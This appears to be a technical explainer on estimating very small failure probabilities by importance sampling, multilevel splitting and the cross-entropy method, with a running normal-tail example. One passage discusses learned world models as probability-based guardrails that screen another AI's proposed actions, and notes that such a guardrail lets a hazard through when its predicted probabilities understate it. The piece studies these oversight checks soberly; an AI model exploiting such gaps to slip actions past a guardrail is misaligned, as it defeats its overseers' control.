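# Importance sampling and multilevel splitting for estimating very small failure probabilities

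## Why can ordinary simulation not measure very small failure probabilities?

Rare-event simulation is a family of statistical methods for estimating the probability of events so unlikely that an ordinary computer simulation would almost never produce one. The events are usually failures. Tuffin (2015), in *Rare event simulation applied to dependability analysis*, lists the collision of two aircraft, radiation getting through a nuclear shield and the ruin of an insurance company, and notes that such probabilities often lie between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-10}$, or lower. The mathematical models of these systems are mostly too complicated to solve directly, which leaves simulation as the only tool, but ordinary simulation fails at probabilities this small.

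### The set-up

Here, a *simulator* is any program that takes random inputs and produces an outcome that counts as either failure or no failure. The inputs, such as wind loads on a bridge or the movements of other cars on a road, follow a *base distribution*, the probability distribution that determines how likely each input is. The inputs that lead to failure make up the *failure region*, and the failure probability $p$ is the probability that an input drawn from the base distribution falls in this region.

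Most simulators can also supply a *score*, a number for how close a run came to failing. *A survey of rare event simulation methods for static input–output models* (Morio, Balesdent and colleagues, 2014) writes the failure probability as $p = P(\phi(X) > S)$, where $X$ is the random input, $\phi$ is the function that turns an input into a score, and $S$ is the threshold beyond which the run counts as a failure. For aircraft, the usual score is the miss distance, the gap between two planes at their closest approach. Smaller distances are worse, so the inequality flips. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. The score matters because it gives information about runs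 that did not fail, and plain simulation discards that information.

We use one small example throughout. The input is a standard normal variable, a draw from the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulator returns this number unchanged as the score, and a run fails if the score exceeds 5. The probability of failure is about $2.87 \times 10^{-7}$, or one in 3.5 million. Numerical integration of the bell curve gives this probability to as many digits as we want, so we can check every simulation estimate against the right answer.

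### What plain Monte Carlo costs

The obvious way to estimate $p$ is to draw $n$ independent inputs from the base distribution, run the simulator on each, and divide the number of failures by $n$. This method is called plain (or "crude") Monte Carlo. It requires no knowledge of how the simulator works, and it is unbiased, meaning that the estimates average out to $p$ over many repetitions. However, individual estimates can be far from $p$.

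To see how far, write 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that does not. The average of this variable is $p$. Because $1^2 = 1$ and $0^2 = 0$, the average of its square is also $p$, so its variance is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ independent runs divides the variance by $n$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

Taken at face value this looks like good news, because the variance shrinks along with $p$. In the running example a million runs give a standard deviation of about $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$, which sounds very precise. But the quantity under study is only $2.87 \times 10^{-7}$, so the typical error is nearly twice as large as the thing itself. People who work on rare events therefore look at the *relative error*, the standard deviation of the estimator divided by $p$:

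$$\mathrm{RE} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

*Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) points out that, for a fixed number of runs, the relative error grows without limit as $p$ goes to zero. In the formula, $np$ is the expected number of failures, so precision depends on that number, however many runs it takes to reach it. An expected 100 failures gives a relative error of 10 percent, and reducing the error to 1 percent takes 10,000.

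For the running example the figures are these:

| Runs | Expected failures | Relative error | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 590% | 97% |
| 1 million | 0.29 | 187% | 75% |
| 10 million | 2.9 | 59% | 6% |
| 100 million | 29 | 19% | practically none |
| 349 million | 100 | 10% | practically none |
| 34.9 billion | 10,000 | 1% | practically none |

A relative error of 10 percent therefore takes about 350 million runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same calculation in round numbers, as a rule of thumb that a probability of about $10^{-r}$ needs $10^{r+2}$ samples for an error of 10 percent. Tuffin's stricter standard requires the 95 percent confidence interval to extend no more than 10 percent to either side of the estimate. This multiplies the number of runs by $1.96^2$, or about 3.84, which makes it 1.3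 billion in the running example.

Whether this is a problem depends on how long each run takes. A laptop can draw 350 million normal variables in seconds. With a simulator that needs one second per run, the same number of runs takes eleven years on a single processor, and with one that needs a minute it takes more than six centuries. A thousand processors would cut the eleven years to four days, so brute force sometimes works, but an event ten times rarer needs ten times as much computing. Morio and colleagues therefore call an event rare when its probability is below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of runs the computing budget allows. By this definition, the same event can be rare for a detailed simulation of airflow but not for a ten-line program.

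### When no failure turns up

Suppose an analyst simulates the running example a million times. There is a three-in-four chance that no run fails, which gives an estimate of zero. There is about a one-in-five chance that exactly one run fails, which gives an estimate of $10^{-6}$, three and a half times the true probability. Although the method is unbiased, no possible outcome comes close to the truth, because the estimate can only be a whole number of millionths.

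When a simulation produces no failures, the usual error bar does not show how uncertain the estimate of zero is. The textbook 95 percent interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which uses the estimate $\hat p$ in place of the unknown $p$, so when $\hat p$ is zero the width is zero too. Tuffin remarks that for rare events the interval runs from 0 to 0 in most cases. Read literally, this means that failure is certain to be impossible, even though the data cannot distinguish a probability of one in ten million from one in ten billion. A single failure in a million runs hardly helps, because the lower end of the interval is then negative.

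Even when no simulation run fails, the number of runs gives an upper bound on the failure probability $p$. The chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. Since $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$ for small $p$, this means $p \approx 3/n$. Any larger $p$ would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time, so no failures in $n$ trials puts $p$ below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming complication rates of zero for new endoscopic operations, and gave it as valid for more than 30 patients.

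If a million runs of the running example produce no failures, the bound is $3 \times 10^{-6}$, about ten times the true value. Showing that a probability lies below one in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure. The same arithmetic explains why road testing alone would need enormous mileages to prove a car safe. The bound is valid only if the trials are independent draws from the distribution of interest.

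Using $3/n$ as an estimate of $p$ errs high, but it can make another risk that depends on $p$ look too small. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example. Smith's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The programme had never produced a false positive, so the rule of three bounds the false-positive rate at 3 in 13,000. With that rate, Bayes' rule gives her about a 2 percent chance of having the disorder, whereas the observed rate of zero gives 100 percent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback preferred to combine the record with what medical experts had told them about the test, which gave a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a chance of about 5 percent.

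Their Bayesian remedy is to start with a prior distribution, which expresses what one believed about $p$ before the trials, and update it with the results. This gives a full distribution for $p$ rather than only an upper bound. But with no failures in the data, the answer depends heavily on the prior, even among priors that are supposed to carry no information. After a million runs of the running example without a failure, a uniform prior gives an average value for $p$ of about $10^{-6}$, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives half that. The runs can't show which is closer to the true value. Using real prior knowledge is surely right when it exists, as it did for the screening test, but without it we need to observe some failures.

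### Two ways to see more failures

*Importance sampling* draws the inputs from an altered distribution, under which failures are common, then weights each sample to correct for the change. *Splitting*, closely related to what structural engineers call subset simulation, keeps the original distribution and reaches failure in stages. It copies the runs that get partway to failure, drops the others, and multiplies together the fractions that make it from each stage to the next. A one-in-a-million event can be divided into six successive one-in-ten events, each easy to measure. L'Ecuyer and colleagues called these the two major approaches in 2006, and *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) still divides the field the same way. Morio and colleagues also cover other methods, which extrapolate from ordinary samples into the tail. *Integration of local and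 global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) cites the same $1/p$ growth in computation as a reason to use surrogates, which are fast approximations that do much of the simulator's work.

### When the simulator is itself learned

In the classical applications, people wrote the simulator themselves, from the laws of mechanics or the rules of a queue. A *world model* is a simulator of a different kind, because it is learned. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models for robots and vehicles, describes their task as predicting how the relevant parts of the environment will develop, given the history so far and, optionally, a planned series of actions. The predictions may be video frames, object positions or internal variables that no person could read. If a user can run the model repeatedly to generate simulated sequences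 of events, or *rollouts*, it is a simulator in the sense above, and the user can at least try to count failures in the rollouts.

The main reason to want harm probabilities from such a model is to decide whether to let an AI system act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One of its uses would be as a guardrail. When another AI proposes an action, Scientist AI would compute the probability of various harms that could follow, and the action would go ahead only if the risk was tolerable. The paper uses "world model" somewhat differently, for a component that generates theories to explain data, while a second component answers questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later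 version of the proposal, gives a more exact rule, under which the system withholds an answer when the predicted odds of harm from giving it exceed the odds of harm from staying silent by more than a set factor.

The probability that any single action causes serious harm would have to be very small. An agent that takes a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, causes one disaster a day on average. A guardrail for that agent has to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, and counting failures in ordinary simulation becomes impractical in that range.

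### Three different questions

People who ask whether a system is safe may be asking any of three questions, and they can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Falsification is the search for a failure, to establish whether one exists. Corso and colleagues define it as finding any disturbance that makes the system violate its safety requirement. In the running example, the number 6 is enough. One such case proves that a failure exists, however unlikely that case is. A search that finds no failure is far less conclusive, because ruling out every failure in a system too complex to analyse could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. Their survey treats the search for the *most likely* failure as a separate task. In the running example, that failure is just above 5, at the edge of the failure region, but knowing its location does not give the probability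 of the whole region.

The probability $p$ discussed above is how often the simulator produces a failure. It has a definite value once the simulator, the base distribution and the definition of failure are fixed, even if it is impractical to compute.

A simulator may misrepresent how often failures occur in the real world. More runs bring the estimate closer to $p$, the simulator's failure probability, but they don't narrow the gap between $p$ and the true frequency. Bengio and colleagues make this distinction in their mathematics, using one symbol for the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the available data and another for the unknown process that generates events. Their safety result holds relative to the ideal reasoner's probabilities. If those probabilities understate a hazard, the guardrail can let it through even when it approximates them perfectly.

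## How does importance sampling work, and how can it mislead?

Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution, which statisticians call the *proposal distribution*. In the running example it could be a normal distribution centred at 5 instead of 0. Half of the runs would then fail, and each failure would get a very small weight.

### The likelihood ratio

Write $f$ for the density of the base distribution, $g$ for the density of the proposal and $A$ for the failure region. The failure probability is the integral of $f$ over $A$. Multiplying and dividing by $g$ gives

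$$p = \int_A f(x)\,dx = \int_A \frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,g(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_g\big[L(X)\,1_A(X)\big], \qquad L(x) = \frac{f(x)}{g(x)},$$

where $1_A(x)$ is 1 for an input that leads to failure and 0 otherwise. The function $L$ is the *likelihood ratio*. The last expression is an average over draws from $g$, so simulation can estimate it. The user draws $n$ inputs from the proposal, runs the simulator on each, adds up the likelihood ratios of the runs that fail, and divides by $n$. Each term in the sum has expectation $p$, so the estimate does too, which proves that the method is unbiased.

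The proof works for any proposal that meets the *support condition*, which requires $g$ to be positive wherever $f$ is positive inside the failure region. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (Wang, Katsevich and Tong, 2026) points out that if the proposal can't reach some part of the region, the estimate falls short by exactly that part's share of the failure probability, and more samples do not help.

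Unbiasedness alone is a weak guarantee, because the estimate can still vary wildly. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\int_A \frac{f(x)^2}{g(x)}\,dx - p^2\right).$$

The integral becomes large if the proposal gives some part of the failure region too little probability compared with the base distribution. Dividing the variance by $p^2$ gives the *relative variance*, the square of the relative error.

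### The perfect proposal

One proposal has no variance at all. Take the base distribution, cut away everything outside the failure region, and rescale what remains so that it integrates to one:

$$g^*(x) = \frac{f(x)\,1_A(x)}{p}.$$

Every draw from $g^*$ is a failure with likelihood ratio $f(x)/g^*(x) = p$, so a single draw gives the exact answer. But computing that ratio requires the formula for $g^*$, which contains $p$. Tuffin remarks that anyone who could use this proposal would have no need to simulate. One can draw from $g^*$ without knowing $p$, for example by running plain Monte Carlo and keeping the failures, but the weights of those draws still can't be computed without $p$.

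The perfect proposal is still useful as something to imitate. In one of Tuffin's examples, 30 links connect the nodes of a network shaped like a dodecahedron. Each link fails independently with the same small probability, and the goal is to estimate the probability that two given nodes lose contact. The perfect proposal would sample the links one at a time, with odds that depend on the unknown probability of disconnection given the links sampled so far. Tuffin and his co-authors replaced that unknown with a rough guess, the probability of the most likely set of link failures that would separate the two nodes. With a link failure probability of one in ten thousand, the nodes lose contact with probability $2 \times 10^{-12}$, and the relative error of a single run was 1.7 percent. With a link failure probability of one in ten, it was 120 percent, because the guess is better when failures are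 rarer. Each run took 16 times as long as a plain one, which matters little at these probabilities.

### Tilting towards the most likely failure

Most problems don't offer such a convenient guess. The classical recipe is *exponential tilting*, which multiplies the base density by $e^{\theta x}$ and rescales:

$$g_\theta(x) = \frac{e^{\theta x} f(x)}{M(\theta)}, \qquad M(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[e^{\theta X}\big].$$

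For a standard normal variable, $M(\theta) = e^{\theta^2/2}$, and the tilted distribution is normal with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1. The likelihood ratio is $e^{\theta^2/2 - \theta x}$.

*Large deviations theory*, the branch of probability that studies how fast rare probabilities shrink, suggests how far to tilt. Its central idea is that a rare event, when it happens, almost always happens in the least unlikely way. If the inputs are independent standard normals, their joint density falls off as $e^{-\|x\|^2/2}$, so the most likely failure is the point of the failure region nearest the origin. Engineers call this the design point, and physicists call it the instanton. The standard tilt centres the proposal there. In the running example, the point is 5, and 99.7 percent of the failure probability lies between 5 and 6.

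With the proposal centred at 5, a draw at exactly 5 has weight $e^{-12.5}$, or about $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$, and a draw at 6 has weight $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$. Completing the square in the variance formula gives

$$\int_5^\infty \frac{f(x)^2}{g(x)}\,dx = e^{25}\,P(Z > 10) \approx 5.49 \times 10^{-13},$$

where $Z$ is standard normal. Dividing by $p^2$ and subtracting 1 leaves a relative variance of 5.7 per sample. With 10,000 samples the relative error is $\sqrt{5.7/10{,}000}$, or 2.4 percent. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 6 billion runs for the same precision.

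The same formula works for other centres:

| Centre of the proposal | Relative variance per sample |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain Monte Carlo) | 3.5 million |
| 3 | 60 |
| 5 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 463 |
| 10 | 1.2 million |
| 11 | 276 million |

Shifting the proposal too far toward failure is as bad as not shifting it far enough. A proposal centred at 10 makes practically every run fail, which looks like a success. But nearly three out of four samples of 10,000 draws include nothing below 6, where almost all the failure probability lies, and their estimates are at most a few percent of the true value. Tuffin finds the same pattern for a component with a constant failure rate of 0.1 per unit of time, which has about a 10 percent chance of failing within one unit. By his formula, simulating at 20 times the true rate cuts the variance by a factor of about 17. At 60 times the true rate the gain is gone, and at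 70 times the variance is double that of plain Monte Carlo.

### Half the truth, with a small error bar

Now suppose a run fails if the input is above 5 *or* below −5. The failure probability doubles to $5.73 \times 10^{-7}$. An analyst who knows only about the failures above 5 keeps the proposal centred at 5. Paul Glasserman and Yashan Wang published similar counterexamples in 1997.

A draw from this proposal lands below −5 only if it falls more than ten standard deviations below the mean. This has probability $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$, so in practice 10,000 draws never include one. The analyst sees the same draws and weights as before and reports $2.87 \times 10^{-7}$ with a relative error of 2.4 percent, although the true probability is twice as large. Nothing in the output looks suspicious. Half of the draws fail, no weight is unusually large, and a second run with fresh random numbers agrees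 with the first.

A normal density is positive everywhere, so the support condition holds here and the estimator is still unbiased. The missing half of the average comes from draws below −5, which have enormous weights but almost never occur. At a billion draws per second, the first would take about four million years on average. A single draw at −5 has weight $e^{37.5}$, about $1.9 \times 10^{16}$, and would raise the average over 10,000 draws to nearly two trillion, although the quantity being estimated cannot exceed 1. The lower tail adds $e^{25}/2$, about $3.6 \times 10^{10}$, to the integral in the variance formula, so the true relative variance is about $10^{23}$ per sample, compared with 1.7 million for plain Monte Carlo.

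An estimate can be accurate even when its true variance is enormous. If the lower failure threshold in the example moves from −5 to −6, the true relative variance is still above $10^{23}$, for the same reason. But the overlooked tail now holds only 0.3 percent of the failure probability, so the analyst's estimate is almost exactly right. Across the two versions of the example, neither the reported variance nor the true variance reliably indicates how close the estimate is to the true probability.

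Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, give two conditions for the standard tilt to be safe. The failure region must have a single nearest point to the origin, and no other point in the region may be closer to that point's mirror image across the origin. The example with thresholds at 5 and −5 breaks both conditions, and the version with −6 breaks only the second. They add that the global condition is hard to verify with many inputs.

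### Mixture proposals

An analyst who knows about both failures can fix the problem by tossing a fair coin for each draw to choose between the normal centred at 5 and the one centred at −5. The proposal density is the average of the two normal densities, and the likelihood ratio must use this average, whichever normal the draw came from. A draw at −5 now has a weight of about $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$ instead of $1.9 \times 10^{16}$. By symmetry the relative variance is again 5.7 per sample, so 10,000 samples give an error of 2.4 percent, and this time the figure is correct. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, credit Hesterberg with an early suggestion of mixtures and commend a later version by Owen and Zhou.

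A mixture can also guard against failures that nobody has found. If one draw in ten comes from the base distribution, $g$ is at least $f/10$ everywhere and no weight can exceed 10. The variance is then at most about ten times that of plain Monte Carlo for the same number of runs. In the two-sided example, mixing 10 percent of the base distribution with the normal centred at 5 lowers the relative variance from $10^{23}$ to about 9 million.

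Drawing some samples from the base distribution protects against extremely large weights but rarely finds the missing failures. Of 10,000 draws, about 1,000 come from the base distribution, and the chance that any of them falls below −5 is about 0.03 percent. The analyst would almost certainly still report about half the true failure probability. To get the right answer from a mixture, the analyst first has to know roughly where each important failure lies.

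### Weight collapse

With many inputs, small mismatches between the proposal and the base distribution compound. Suppose the running example had 100 extra standard normal inputs that don't affect failure, and the proposal sampled each with a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1. A run's likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios for all its inputs. Each extra input multiplies the integral in the variance formula by only 1.05, but 100 of them multiply it by 134, and 1,000 by about $2 \times 10^{21}$. In any actual sample, a few runs end up with nearly all the weight and the rest contribute practically nothing, which is called *weight collapse*.

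The danger comes from changing many inputs at once, or from estimating how to change them with limited data, not from the number of inputs alone. If the proposal had left the extra inputs unchanged, each would have contributed a ratio of exactly 1, and even 1,000 of them would not have made the estimate worse.

Chatterjee and Diaconis draw sequences of 100 fair-coin tosses and reweight them to represent a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. They estimate the total probability, which is 1, so the error is easy to see. The estimated standard deviation stays fairly small at every sample size up to a million, including sizes at which the estimate is wrong.

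They also prove that this is a general weakness of the usual check, which an estimate passes once its estimated variance falls below some tolerance. For any tolerance, there is a fixed sample size by which the estimate will probably have passed, whatever the problem, although some problems need far more samples than that. Their bound on this sample size is about $10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem shows a flaw in principle, and the coin example is the more practical warning.

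As an alternative, Chatterjee and Diaconis propose calculating the largest weight as a share of the total, averaging this share over repeated samples, and trusting the result only if the average is small, say under 1 percent. This test catches weight collapse, where a few weights dominate, but it would miss the problem in the two-sided example. There the largest weight among 10,000 draws is about 0.1 percent of the total, because the sample doesn't include the draws that would have very large weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample, in which half of the target probability is on a single point that the sampler almost never draws.

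### How many samples are enough?

The answer given by Chatterjee and Diaconis uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a target density $\nu$ and a proposal density $g$ it is

$$D(\nu\,\|\,g) = \mathbb{E}_\nu\left[\log \frac{\nu(X)}{g(X)}\right],$$

the average, over draws from the target, of the logarithm of the density ratio. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it usually changes if they swap places. For a rare event the target is the perfect proposal $g^*$, the base distribution restricted to failures. Their theorem puts the required sample size at roughly

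$$n \approx e^{D(g^*\|\,g)}.$$

The ratio $\hat p/p$ is close to 1 with many more samples than this, but with many fewer the estimate is very likely too low, because the sample does not yet include the draws that account for most of the probability.

In plain Monte Carlo the density ratio equals $1/p$ at every failure, so the divergence is $\log(1/p)$ and the formula gives $n \approx 1/p$, or 3.5 million in the running example. This is the average number of runs needed to see one failure. For the proposal centred at 5, the divergence is 1.63 and the formula gives about 5 samples. At these sample sizes the estimate only starts to have the right size, and reducing the error to a few percent takes many more samples.

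Weights collapse because the required sample size grows exponentially with the divergence. For independent inputs the divergences add, so the required sample sizes multiply. In the coin example the divergence is 8.2, which gives about 3,700 samples, although fluctuations in the weights make this uncertain by a factor of about 50 either way. With 1,000 tosses instead of 100, the divergence is 82 and the required sample size is about $5 \times 10^{35}$.

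The theorem is sharp only if the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average. In the two-sided example, the log-weight takes very different values in the two tails, and neither is close to the average. With the proposal centred at 5, the divergence is 26.9, which corresponds to 470 billion samples, but the probability that even this many draws include one below −5 is only a few in a trillion.

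*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate converges to the truth, in the sense that $\hat p/p$ tends to 1, if and only if $L(X)/(np)$ tends to zero, where $X$ is an input drawn from $g^*$ and $L(X)$ is its likelihood ratio. So $n$ must be large compared with $L(x)/p$ for nearly every way of failing, including the ones the proposal neglects. For failures just below −5, $L(x)/p$ is around $10^{23}$, which agrees with the four-million-year wait.

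Other authors use the chi-squared divergence, which for a rare event is the relative variance per sample. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) derives both a sufficient and a necessary sample size from it. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) compares several measures and finds that the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergences give sharper lower limits on the sample size than the symmetric alternatives it considers. The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than the Kullback–Leibler divergence to rare, huge weights. Li and colleagues show that if the proposal for a standard normal tail is a normal with mean 0 and half the variance, the chi-squared divergence is infinite but the Kullback–Leibler divergence is finite.

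This gap matters when choosing a proposal. Beh and colleagues study the normal distribution closest to $g^*$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the cross-entropy method also looks for. For a one-sided normal tail, its divergence stays bounded however rare the event becomes, so any number of samples that grows as the event gets rarer is eventually enough. But this normal is so narrow that the estimator's variance is infinite. Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster once there are enough runs for both methods to work. That takes several multiples of $1/p$ runs, so the conjecture barely weakens the case for importance sampling when runs are scarce.

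### Proposals that fit the failure region

Li and colleagues prove that even when the standard tilt is safe, its relative error grows slowly as events become rarer. This happens because the tilt spreads its draws too widely. A normal centred at 5 has a width of about 1, but most of the failure probability lies in a layer about 0.2 thick just above 5. In one dimension, the relative error grows as the square root of the threshold. With 10,000 samples, it is 2.4 percent at a threshold of 5 and 3.4 percent at a threshold of 10, where the probability is $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$.

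A better-shaped proposal removes this waste. Beyond 5, the normal density falls almost exactly like an exponential with rate 5, so a suitable proposal is 5 plus an exponential variable with that rate. The likelihood ratio at a distance $y$ above the threshold is then a constant times $e^{-y^2/2}$, which barely varies where most samples fall. The relative variance drops from 5.7 to 0.005, so nine samples give the same accuracy as 10,000 did before.

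Two papers from late 2026, one by Li and colleagues and one by Wang and colleagues, independently extend this idea to many inputs. Both methods start from the most likely failure point and approximate the boundary of the failure region there with a parabola. The proposal is exponential in the direction pointing into the region and normal along the boundary, with a spread that depends on the boundary's curvature. Since the true boundary may dip below the parabola, a proposal confined to one side of the parabola would violate the support condition, so both methods also draw some samples from the other side.

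Li and colleagues also test a *control variate*. They use the same draws to estimate a related quantity whose true value is known, here the probability of failure under the parabolic boundary, and use the error in that estimate to partly correct the main one. They prove, after excluding some unlikely extreme draws, that the control variate stops the tilt's error from growing, and that the new proposal makes the error shrink as the event becomes rarer.

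The main test is a wave equation with random forcing and 2,000 random inputs. Failure means that the wave height at one point exceeds a given level. The table shows the typical relative error with 10,000 samples. The last column is for a blend of the new proposal and the tilt, with a control variate.

| Failure probability | Standard tilt | Tilt with control variate | New proposal | Blend with control variate |
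|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 6.6% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| $3.6 \times 10^{-18}$ | 8.3% | 4.6% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| $3.3 \times 10^{-154}$ | 14.1% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

The number of samples needed scales with the square of the error, so the blend cuts it by a factor of more than 400 in the last row and about 9 in the first. Few people need to estimate a probability of $10^{-154}$, so the smaller reduction is more relevant. For an even more common event, with a probability of about 1 in 3,000, the new proposal alone did worse than the standard tilt, which is why the blend was introduced. Errors hardly changed between 1,000 and 4,000 inputs, as expected for proposals that barely change most inputs.

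Wang and colleagues compared their method with the standard tilt and several fitted normal proposals in four tests. When they placed half of the draws on each side of the parabola, their variance was lower than the tilt's by a factor of about 10 for a parabolic failure region, 5 for the outside of an ellipsoid and 10 for a large loss on a stock portfolio. Placing 90 percent of the draws on the failure side raised the last two factors to about 20 and 40. In the fourth test, diffusion through a material with random properties, the 90 percent version had roughly a tenth of the variance of the best competing method. Wang and colleagues also give an explicit error bound for a finite number of inputs and a finite degree of rarity, whereas Li and colleagues treat the limit of ever rarer events.

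These variances are measured, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a measured variance can severely understate the true one when the sample misses rare, large weights. Their bound applies to the estimate only if the draws stay within a region around the most likely failure, which they do with high probability. The problem in the two-sided example would also go unnoticed here, because a proposal built around one failure point contains no information about a distant one.

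Both methods also need a smooth boundary and its curvature at the most likely failure, which users typically obtain from derivatives of the simulator. A program that returns only "failed" or "did not fail" does not provide these derivatives. Where derivatives exist, repeating the search for the most likely failure from different starting points is a partial safeguard. Li and colleagues did this for the wave equation and found several other local candidates, all less likely than the one they had used.

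## How does the cross-entropy method find a sampling distribution?

The cross-entropy method fits a proposal distribution using only the scores of simulation runs, so it needs neither derivatives nor advance knowledge of where the failures lie. Reuven Rubinstein developed it in the late 1990s. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) traces it to a 1997 algorithm that tuned the proposal to minimise the variance of the estimate. Rubinstein then minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which made the calculations much simpler.

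### The objective and the update

The user first chooses a family of distributions $g_v$, such as all normal distributions, with $v$ standing for the mean and covariance. The aim is to find the member closest to the perfect proposal $g^*$, the base distribution restricted to failures:

$$D(g^*\,\|\,g_v) = \mathbb{E}_{g^*}[\ln g^*(X)] - \mathbb{E}_{g^*}[\ln g_v(X)].$$

The first term does not depend on $v$, so minimising the divergence means maximising $\mathbb{E}_{g^*}[\ln g_v(X)]$. Substituting $g^* = f\,1_A/p$ turns this into

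$$v^* = \arg\max_v\; \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}_f\big[1_A(X)\ln g_v(X)\big].$$

The unknown $p$ is now just a constant factor, which does not affect where the maximum lies. This is why the method can aim at $g^*$ without knowing $p$. To estimate the expectation, the user draws $X_1, \dots, X_N$ from any convenient proposal $g_w$ and gives each draw the weight $w_i = 1_A(X_i)\,f(X_i)/g_w(X_i)$. What remains is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit with weighted data. For a normal family, setting the derivatives to zero gives the weighted mean and covariance of the failures:

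$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_i w_i X_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{\sum_i w_i (X_i-\hat\mu)(X_i-\hat\mu)^\top}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

*The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013) names such explicit formulas as the main advantage of the cross-entropy method over minimising the variance directly. The objective also rules out proposals that rarely reach failure. Beh and colleagues' paper on consistency proves that a proposal with divergence $D$ from $g^*$ produces failures in at least a fraction $e^{-D}$ of its draws.

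### Climbing to the failure region

These formulas are useless at the start, because a sample from the base distribution contains no failures and every weight is zero. Rubinstein's remedy was to approach the failure threshold through a series of easier levels:

1. Draw $N$ inputs from the current proposal, beginning with the base distribution, and run the simulator on each.
2. Set the level at the score that the best 10 percent of runs reach. If this is beyond the failure threshold, use the failure threshold instead.
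3. Refit the proposal with the formulas above, treating every run that reaches the level as a failure.
4. If the level is still short of the failure threshold, return to step 1 with the new proposal.
5. Otherwise, draw a fresh sample from the last fitted proposal and compute the importance sampling estimate.

In the running example, suppose the family is all normal distributions with standard deviation 1, so that only the centre needs fitting. With very large samples the rounds go as follows:

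| Round | Centre of the proposal | Level | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 5 | 5.19 |

In round 2, the top tenth of the draws average 3.51. The lowest of these are the most probable under the base distribution, so they get the most weight and bring the new centre down to 3.32. This is the average of a standard normal variable given that it exceeds 3.04.

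The final proposal is as good as the one centred at 5 in the previous section, so 10,000 final draws again give a relative error of about 2.4 percent. Including the 1,000 runs in each fitting round, the total is 14,000.

Fitting the width as well gives a final standard deviation of 0.18. The method then takes seven rounds instead of four to reach the target threshold, because the top tenth of draws from a narrow proposal lies close to its centre. The final estimate has infinite variance, for the reason given earlier. Even so, 10,000 draws typically give an error of about 1 percent, because the draws with enormous weights lie well above 6 and only about three draws in a million exceed 6.

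When there are several inputs, the fitted distributions also show which ones matter. Kroese and colleagues estimate the probability that a project of ten tasks takes at least 20 units of time, where the task durations are independent exponential variables with mean 1. After five rounds, the fitted mean durations of three tasks on the longer paths had risen to between 3.7 and 4.0, while the mean for one task that lies only on a two-task path had risen only to 1.2. A final sample of a million gave $1.72 \times 10^{-6}$ with an estimated relative error of 2 percent, compared with 60 percent for plain Monte Carlo with the same sample size.

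### Why the final sample must be fresh

The proof that importance sampling is unbiased assumes a proposal chosen independently of the draws, and reusing the fitting sample breaks this assumption. Reuse also makes it easy to compute the weights with the wrong density. The draws in round 4 come from the normal centred at 4.80. If an analyst weights them as if they came from the new proposal, centred at 5.19, the estimate is about 7 percent too low, however many draws there are.

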